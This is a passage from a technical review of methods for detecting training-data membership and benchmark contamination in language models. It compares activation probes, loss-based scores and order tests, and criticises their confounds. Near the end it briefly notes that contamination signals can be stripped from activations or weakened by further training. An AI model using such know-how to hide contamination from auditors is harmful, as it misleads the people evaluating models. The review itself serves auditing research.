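| Min-K% Prob | 0.509 | 0.547 | 0.626 |
| Loss | 0.509 | 0.538 | 0.592 |
| Probe, real texts | 0.482 | 0.460 | 0.480 |

The probe was no better than guessing even on trap sequences that the model had seen 1,000 times, although the loss alone gave a clear signal there. This is a serious problem for a method that is supposed to reveal more than the loss does. It doesn't settle how well the probe works on ordinary prose, because the traps are deliberately improbable text and the probe transfers badly between domains. Asking a model whether near-nonsense is "correct" also may not produce a useful activation. Still, no result on ArxivMIA or WikiMIA offsets this failure, because on both benchmarks the probe could be detecting when a text was written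 instead of whether the model was trained on it.

### LUMIA trains on the benchmark's labels

Several later methods also use activations, and their reported scores are much higher. Ibanez-Lissen and colleagues average the activations over all the tokens of a text, train a small neural network on each layer's averages using the benchmark's labels, and pick the layer with the highest AUC. Their method, LUMIA, scores 0.842 on ArxivMIA's computer science abstracts and 0.646 on the mathematics ones. They report 0.673 and 0.574 for Liu and colleagues' method.

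Those two figures come from GPT-Neo models with 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion parameters, respectively. GPT-Neo's developers trained both on the Pile, not RedPajama, and the Pile's arXiv papers stop in July 2020. Any ArxivMIA "member" from the two and a half years after that was not in GPT-Neo's training data, because the paper did not exist when the Pile was put together.

If LUMIA were detecting membership, these wrong labels should have lowered its score. Instead, it scored 17 points higher than the probe did on OpenLLaMA, a model ten times the size that was trained on the right corpus. The obvious explanation is that LUMIA learned to tell older abstracts from newer ones and used the language model only to process the text. Its 0.99 on WikiMIA, the same as the blind classifier's score, supports this explanation. So does its finding that in Pythia models the signal on date-split sets was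 already strongest around layers 3 to 5, since early layers stay relatively close to the words themselves.

Ibanez-Lissen and colleagues acknowledge that the date-split sets are biased, and they also tested LUMIA on MIMIR, which Duan and colleagues built from the Pile's own training and test portions. In the version of MIMIR that discards only non-members with more than 80% overlap in 13-word sequences, LUMIA's AUCs on the 12-billion-parameter Pythia were between 0.57 and 0.60 on every source except GitHub code, compared with 0.48 to 0.53 for the loss on the same texts. Some of this difference probably comes from picking the best of 36 layers on test sets of about 400 texts, where a single AUC has a sampling error of roughly 0.03. There may still be a small real signal, but these AUCs are far below 0.842.

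### NA-PDD and machine-rewritten news

Tang and colleagues removed the difference in dates. Their benchmark, CCNewsPDD, consists of news articles from August 2017. They kept half of them unchanged as members and had software rewrite the other half to produce non-members. In the benchmark's three versions, the software made the non-members by translating the articles into French and back, replacing 15% of the tokens with a language model's guesses, or rewording the whole article.

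Their detector, NA-PDD, is based on which individual neurons a text activates. It uses 100 known members and 100 known non-members to find the neurons that fire at least 1.5 times as often for one group as for the other. It then scores a new text by which set of neurons the text activates more. The table compares NA-PDD with the probe and two loss-based scores.

| Method | Translated, Pythia-2.8B | Translated, OPT-6.7B | Tokens replaced, Pythia-2.8B | Tokens replaced, OPT-6.7B | Reworded, Pythia-2.8B | Reworded, OPT-6.7B |
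|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NA-PDD | 92.4 | 92.1 | 98.8 | 95.2 | 99.6 | 99.7 |
| Probe | 65.3 | 68.8 | 81.3 | 82.3 | 90.7 | 90.1 |
| zlib ratio | 69.9 | 68.0 | 79.4 | 75.6 | 81.7 | 80.7 |
| Loss | 55.2 | 52.6 | 75.7 | 68.5 | 71.0 | 70.3 |

These high scores may not measure memory. Every member is an article as its author wrote it and every non-member is the output of a machine, so a detector of machine-written text would do very well here. A blind classifier would have been the natural check, but none of the nine baselines is one. On Pythia models, zlib barely beats guessing with the Pile's own split but reaches 81.7 here. Pythia's memory did not improve between the two experiments, so these results strongly suggest that the rewriting is responsible for most of the increase.

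On ArxivMIA, where the non-members are ordinary abstracts, NA-PDD drops to 57.2 on TinyLLaMA and 59.3 on OpenLLaMA. The probe scored 53.2 and 59.0 in the same comparison. Tang and colleagues suggest that technical text is harder to memorise, but the lack of machine-written non-members explains the drop at least as well.

The probe's score of 90.7 also weakens its best defence, which is that its training labels were random. In this experiment it was trained on 200 non-members, all of them rewritten articles, half of which were randomly chosen for fine-tuning. It then separated originals from rewrites nine times out of ten. If it detected the rewriting, then random labels do not stop a probe from responding to a difference it was not trained to detect. On the translated version, the probe did worse in larger Pythia models, which fits this reading because a detector of memory should improve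 with model size.

### memTrace on the Pile's own split

*Neural Breadcrumbs* (Makhija, Arivazhagan and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest scores on properly matched texts. Its method, memTrace, computes about 2,000 statistics for each text, such as how concentrated each head's attention is, how much the activations change from layer to layer, and how confident the model's predictions are. A random forest then learns from the benchmark's labels which statistics go with membership. The paper reports an average AUC of 0.85, but its main comparison includes WikiMIA and a similar set of book excerpts, where blind classifiers score above 0.9, so only the MIMIR results can provide much evidence about memory.

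The next table puts them beside the other results on the same version of MIMIR. The blind figures come from Meeus and colleagues.

| Source of texts | Blind classifier | Loss, Pythia-12B | LUMIA, Pythia-12B | memTrace, Pythia-6.9B | memTrace, LLaMA-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.516 | 0.516 | 0.570 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| PubMed Central | 0.508 | 0.506 | 0.580 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Hacker News | 0.497 | 0.512 | 0.584 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
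| GitHub | 0.679 | 0.678 | 0.770 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| DeepMind Mathematics | 0.499 | 0.485 | 0.600 | 0.74 | – |

Outside GitHub, the blind classifier and the loss are both at chance, while memTrace is far above them. This appears to support activation methods. Makhija and colleagues conclude that models have strong internal membership signals that do not show in their outputs.

The last column casts doubt on that conclusion. MIMIR counts a text as a member if it is in the training portion of the Pile, but Meta did not train LLaMA-7B on the Pile. It used its own mixture of public sources, which probably included members and non-members about equally often. The labels should therefore be almost unrelated to what LLaMA was trained on, and a detector of memory should score near 0.5. But memTrace does as well on LLaMA as on the Pythia models, and on Wikipedia, Hacker News and GitHub it scores higher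 on LLaMA than on any of the other six models tested.

It's unclear what memTrace is detecting instead. The blind classifier only counts common words, so it would miss differences in length, formatting or word order. How the texts were processed could also have revealed the labels, for example if members and non-members ran in separate batches padded to different lengths, although Makhija and colleagues say they excluded padding from their statistics. LUMIA was also trained on activations with MIMIR's labels, using a larger Pythia model, but reached only 0.57 on Wikipedia, compared with 0.89 for memTrace. Something other than the model's memory probably accounts for much of that difference.

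One further experiment gives memTrace some support. Makhija and colleagues applied the trained classifier to copies of the texts in which another model had replaced about 15% of the words. On Wikipedia with the 1-billion-parameter Pythia, it classified only 14.6% of the altered members as members. A classifier that relied on topic would have flagged most of them, so memTrace does respond to exact wording. But a classifier that had learned to recognise unaltered prose would also classify the copies as non-members, and that explanation fits the LLaMA result better than memory of the Pile does.

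## Using probes to detect contaminated benchmarks

In February 2026, OpenAI said that SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of whether models can fix real software bugs, had lost its value. According to Epoch AI's September 2026 page on the benchmark, models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

Contamination can greatly raise a benchmark score. In *DICE*, Tu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on general instructions, with and without questions from GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school maths problems. When copies of half the test questions made up about 10% of the training data, accuracy on that half rose from 4.4% to 94.1%. Accuracy on the other half, which was not in the training data, rose only from 5.6% to 15.7%.

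An outsider who suspects a published score is inflated this way could run a probe over the benchmark's questions. Liu and colleagues tried this on a model that other researchers had contaminated on purpose.

### A deliberately contaminated model

Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia text with benchmark questions mixed in. They released it so that others could test detectors on it. Liu and colleagues, who call the model Contam-1.4b, used two of its datasets. They report that the training data included PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions, once and CommonsenseQA twice. Oren and colleagues list neither dataset among those they injected, so these counts come from Liu and colleagues alone.

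For each dataset, Liu and colleagues took 1,000 examples from the contaminated training data as members and 1,000 from the standard dataset as non-members. They trained the probe on synthetic texts and set aside a fifth of the examples to choose its settings, which left 800 members and 800 non-members for the test.

| Score | AUC, PubMedQA (seen once) | AUC, CommonsenseQA (seen twice) |
|---|---|---|
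| Probe, synthetic texts | 54.0 | 51.9 |
| Neighbor | 53.0 | 50.0 |
| Lowercase ratio | 50.7 | 49.2 |
| Smaller-model ratio | 49.5 | 49.5 |
| Loss | 48.0 | 49.9 |
| Min-K% Prob | 47.5 | 49.6 |
| zlib ratio | 46.1 | 48.8 |

The probe comes first on both datasets, which Liu and colleagues take as evidence that it works, though they concede that detection is unsatisfactory overall. With 800 texts a side, the AUC of a method that is only guessing has a standard error of about 1.4 points:

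$$\sqrt{\frac{800+800+1}{12\times 800\times 800}}\approx 0.0144$$

The probe's PubMedQA result is about 2.8 standard errors above guessing. Its CommonsenseQA result is about 1.3 standard errors above, a difference that could easily be chance. On PubMedQA, the probe beats the Neighbor score by one point, which is less than the standard error of either figure.

These calculations don't allow for the choice of layer and learning rate, which favours any probe that responds to a difference between the two samples. The PubMedQA samples may well differ a little. As on ArxivMIA, the zlib ratio scores below chance on PubMedQA, by 2.7 standard errors, and the difference that lowers its score may be raising the probe's. Oddly, the probe also does better on the dataset the model was trained on once than on the one it was trained on twice.

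Even so, this experiment tests memory better than WikiMIA or ArxivMIA, because its members and non-members come from the same datasets and a method can't succeed by telling old texts from new ones. Without that cue, the probe's AUC is 52 to 54, compared with almost 70 on WikiMIA. Part of the gap may come from the model's size or the small number of copies. But this is the only published test of the probe on contaminated benchmark questions with known exposure, and the results give little reason to trust the probe's classification of any single question.

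### Judging a whole benchmark

An auditor usually wants to know whether a model trained on a benchmark as a whole, which is much easier to determine than whether it trained on each question. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, an AUC of 54 means that members score about 0.14 standard deviations higher than non-members on average. This difference is too small to detect from one question, but with 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, the difference between the averages is more than three standard errors.

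Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Dataset Inference*, built a test on this idea. The owner of the data supplies a suspect set and a second set from the same source that the developer could not have had, such as unpublished drafts of a book. The test then has four steps:

1. Compute 52 membership scores for every text, mostly variants of the loss-based scores.
2. On one part of the data, fit a linear regression that learns which scores separate the suspect texts from the unseen ones.
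3. Apply the regression to the rest of the data and use a t-test to check whether the suspect texts look more like members on average.
4. Repeat with ten random splits and combine the p-values.

With 1,000 texts from each set and a threshold of p < 0.1, the test distinguished training data from held-out data in all 20 parts of the Pile for the 12-billion-parameter Pythia. It produced no false positives when both sets were held-out data. The threshold is stricter than it looks because the rule for combining the splits requires the ten p-values to add up to no more than about 0.1. For more than half of the Pile's parts, about 100 texts were enough.

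However, the regression will learn any difference between the two sets, whether or not training caused it. Maini and colleagues therefore require that both sets follow the same distribution and that the second has stayed private. Their method also needs the model's token probabilities. Public benchmarks rarely come with a matching private set. An auditor with access to the weights could add a probe's output as a 53rd score, but would still need that private set.

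Oren and colleagues developed a test that doesn't require non-members. It relies on the fact that the questions in a benchmark file usually appear in an arbitrary order. A model that has never seen the file should assign the published order no higher probability than any other, but a model trained on the file may have learned that order. The test cuts the file into 50 consecutive pieces and compares the log-probability of each piece in its published order with the average over about 50 shuffles of its questions. A t-test then checks whether the published order is consistently more probable.

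On their own contaminated model, every test set that appeared ten or more times in the training data gave a p-value below 10⁻¹⁰. Those that appeared once gave p-values from 0.16 to 0.48, too high to indicate contamination. Detection became reliable at around four copies. Like the probe, the order test has trouble detecting test sets that appear only once or twice.

The order test requires token probabilities but no weights. It detects contamination only if the training data preserved the order of the file, so it would miss questions that entered the training data one at a time or in reworded form. The published order must also be arbitrary. When Oren and colleagues tested MMLU, a collection of 57 exam-style subjects, the test flagged 14 of the subject files as contaminated for models that could not have trained on them. One was GPT-2, which is older than MMLU, and the other had trained only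 on biomedical papers.

### Braun's protocol for activations

Braun tried to hold activation probes to the same statistical standard. The protocol, published in August 2026, tests whole sets of questions and needs no proxy model. It trains a probe directly to separate the suspect benchmark from a reference set that the model under test has not seen.

The protocol is also meant to keep the probe from measuring how well the model can answer the questions instead of whether it saw them in training. If the text includes the answer, the activation at the end of the text partly reflects how plausible the answer is to the model. A probe could then indicate contamination in a clean model just because the suspect questions are slightly easier than the reference questions.

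Matching the two sets for difficulty doesn't solve this, because contamination itself raises accuracy on the suspect questions. The auditor already knew the accuracy was high and wanted to know whether exposure explains it. Braun's protocol therefore takes the activation at the end of the question, before any answer. This should help but may not remove the problem, since the activation at that point could already reflect whether the model will answer correctly.

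Someone who sees only the text of an item should be able to tell no better than chance whether it came from the benchmark or the reference set. Braun describes three ways to get such a reference set. An auditor who controls the training can withhold a random half of the benchmark's questions, which is the only exact method. The other two are to write a matched set of new questions, as GSM1k does for GSM8K, or to use a held-out part of the same corpus. Most benchmarks have no such reference set, and Braun accepts that the protocol can't be used on them.

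Given a suitable reference set, the procedure is as follows:

1. At each layer, train a probe to separate suspect from reference items and measure its accuracy on items left out of its training.
2. Combine the accuracies using weights that sum to zero. Any advantage that is the same at every layer cancels out.
3. Run a placebo comparison between two groups of reference items, neither of which the model has seen. Split them by some surface feature so that their wording differs about as much as that of the real sets, and subtract the result.
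4. Shuffle the suspect and reference labels many times, refit the probes each time, and count how often the shuffled labels give a result at least as large as the real one.

With $A_\ell$ for the accuracy at layer $\ell$ and $w_\ell$ for its weight, the statistic is

$$T=\sum_\ell w_\ell\,(A_\ell-A_\ell^{\text{placebo}}), \qquad \sum_\ell w_\ell=0$$

The test uses a placebo because a probe can detect a difference in wording more easily at some layers than at others. On WikiMIA, placebo accuracy varied by up to 29 points across the layers of one model. In simulations with no contamination, the test gave false alarms up to 72% of the time without a placebo, compared with an intended rate of 5%. With the placebo, the false alarm rate was between 3% and 8%.

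### What the audits found

Braun first audited two small Pythia models. On WikiMIA, a blind classifier separated the two sets with about 86% accuracy, so the protocol returned no verdict. On GitHub and Wikipedia texts from the Pile's training and held-out portions, the blind classifier performed at chance, and all four audits found no evidence of contamination.

The p-values for those four results were all between 0.94 and 1.00. Braun reads the results as a sign that the protocol behaves properly, but if nothing separated the sets, a well-calibrated test would spread its p-values evenly between 0 and 1. The four audits cover only two sources of text, so they are not independent, but the pattern suggests that the placebo subtracts too much. That would also hide a weak signal of real exposure.

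The more informative audits used models from Oren and colleagues, who had injected a random part of PIQA, a benchmark of everyday physical reasoning, into the training data and left out the rest. The injected and withheld questions therefore differ only by chance. Braun compared models trained on the injected questions either 7 or 50 times.

| Copies in training | Text given to the probe | p-value, placebo treated as exact | p-value, placebo's uncertainty included |
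|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Question only | 0.909 | 0.803 |
| 7 | Full record | 0.0075 | 0.0745 |
| 50 | Question only | 0.080 | 0.221 |
| 50 | Full record | 0.210 | 0.312 |

The one apparent detection (p = 0.0075) was suspicious because it came from the model trained on fewer copies, and because the same items gave a result of the opposite sign when the probe was given only the question.

The original calculation also treated the placebo value as exact in the step 4 shuffling, although that value depends on a random split of the reference set. When Braun repeated the split with eight random seeds, the placebo's standard deviation was 1.31 times that of the shuffled results. Including both sources of error makes the null distribution about 1.65 times as wide (√(1 + 1.31²)). A result that had looked 2.4 standard deviations from zero is then about 1.5 away, and its p-value rises to 0.0745. Braun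 did not confirm contamination in any audit.

That is a poor result for a contamination detector, because the model trained on 50 copies had clearly memorised the file. Oren and colleagues' order test, which uses only token probabilities, gave a p-value of about 10⁻³⁸ for the same benchmark and number of copies. The two tests measure different things, and Braun rightly notes that a linear probe can miss a signal that is nonlinear or is elsewhere in the model. Still, as with the trap sequences in CroissantLLM, a method that used activations missed exposure that was detectable from the model's predictions.

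### Better results on fine-tuned models

Tu and colleagues report far higher accuracy with DICE, which targets contamination during fine-tuning. They run the same questions through a contaminated and an uncontaminated copy of a model and find the layer where the activations differ most. They then train a small neural network to identify which copy an activation came from. Because both copies receive the same questions, the network can't rely on differences in wording, which is an advantage over most of the tests discussed so far.

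DICE's AUC was at least 99.4 in all the main tests, even when the contaminated model had trained only on reworded questions. But its labels mark whether a model is contaminated, and it doesn't detect which questions the model has seen. It detected a model trained on one half of GSM8K's test questions just as easily on the other half, with an AUC of 99.9. Tu and colleagues intend this, because they count training on very similar questions as contamination. DICE might therefore also flag a model that learned arithmetic from its developer's own exercises. Across eleven models, DICE's scores also rose with accuracy (R² between 0.61 and 0.75). Contamination would produce that correlation, but it would also appear if DICE were detecting mathematical competence.

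In *LogitTrace*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2025) convert each layer's activation into probabilities for the digits 0 to 9, then train a small network to detect contamination from how these probabilities change from layer to layer. The models tended to settle on a digit earlier on contaminated questions. The network's AUC was between 0.905 and 0.982 on four models, and was above 0.91 when the questions were reworded.

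However, the two groups of questions came from different benchmarks. The contaminated questions were from older competitions and Math500, and the model could complete them word for word. The clean ones came from AIME 2025 and two other sets that He and colleagues describe as newer than the models. So the detector could be responding to differences in problem type or answer form.

Their fine-tuning experiment avoids that objection by keeping the questions and the detector fixed. Before fine-tuning, the detector flagged 2.2% of the target questions. After 32 passes over them, it flagged between 14.9% and 45.1%, depending on how many parameters the fine-tuning could change. Training on the questions therefore raised the detection rate. But even at the top of that range, the detector missed more than half of the questions, even though the model could now reproduce 78.5% of them exactly. A model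 that has learned to solve a problem might also settle on its answer early. To rule out this explanation for the increase, one would need to fine-tune a model on other problems of the same kind and check that the detector does not flag more of the target questions.

### Obstacles to a real audit

All of these activation methods need the model's weights, which the developers of the leading commercial models don't release. Developers can check for contamination by searching their own training data, so probes are mainly useful for open-weight models whose training data is undisclosed. The probe of Liu et al. would also need fresh texts and another proxy model for each new kind of benchmark.

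A developer may also want to hide the contamination. Braun notes that existing techniques can remove a linear signal from a model's activations while leaving its behaviour largely intact. Ordinary training can also weaken other detectors. *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that a short period of reinforcement learning after contaminated fine-tuning weakened the evidence of contamination while benchmark scores stayed inflated. For example, the average AUC of the loss fell from about 75 to 61 as the gap in loss between seen and unseen questions narrowed. A probe doesn't measure that gap directly, so this figure doesn't show how well a probe would work after the same training.

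Methods for testing whole benchmarks for contamination have not proved dependable either. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) reports the right outcome in only 201 of 335 evaluations (60%). Dataset inference raised false alarms when the suspect and reference sets differed in distribution. A variant called Post-Hoc Dataset Inference had too little statistical power on benchmarks of typical size. The paper concludes that statistical detection can't yet replace openness about training data.

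*When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) argues that researchers often confuse the problem of a mismatched reference set, which makes a positive result meaningless, with that of too small a sample, which makes a negative result meaningless. A larger sample helps only with the second problem. If the reference set is mismatched, it just makes a false positive look more certain. Audits of newer benchmarks that test models as agents also face the sample-size problem. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) compared how well models found the relevant files in benchmark tasks and in matched control tasks. Every estimate favoured the benchmark tasks, but all the main confidence intervals included zero.

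Benchmark creators could make contamination easier to detect with little effort. Oren and colleagues ask them to shuffle their questions before release and to say that they did, which would make the order test valid. Braun asks them to set aside a random share of the questions and release it separately. As long as that share stayed out of training data, it would give auditors the matched non-members that both dataset inference and activation probes need.
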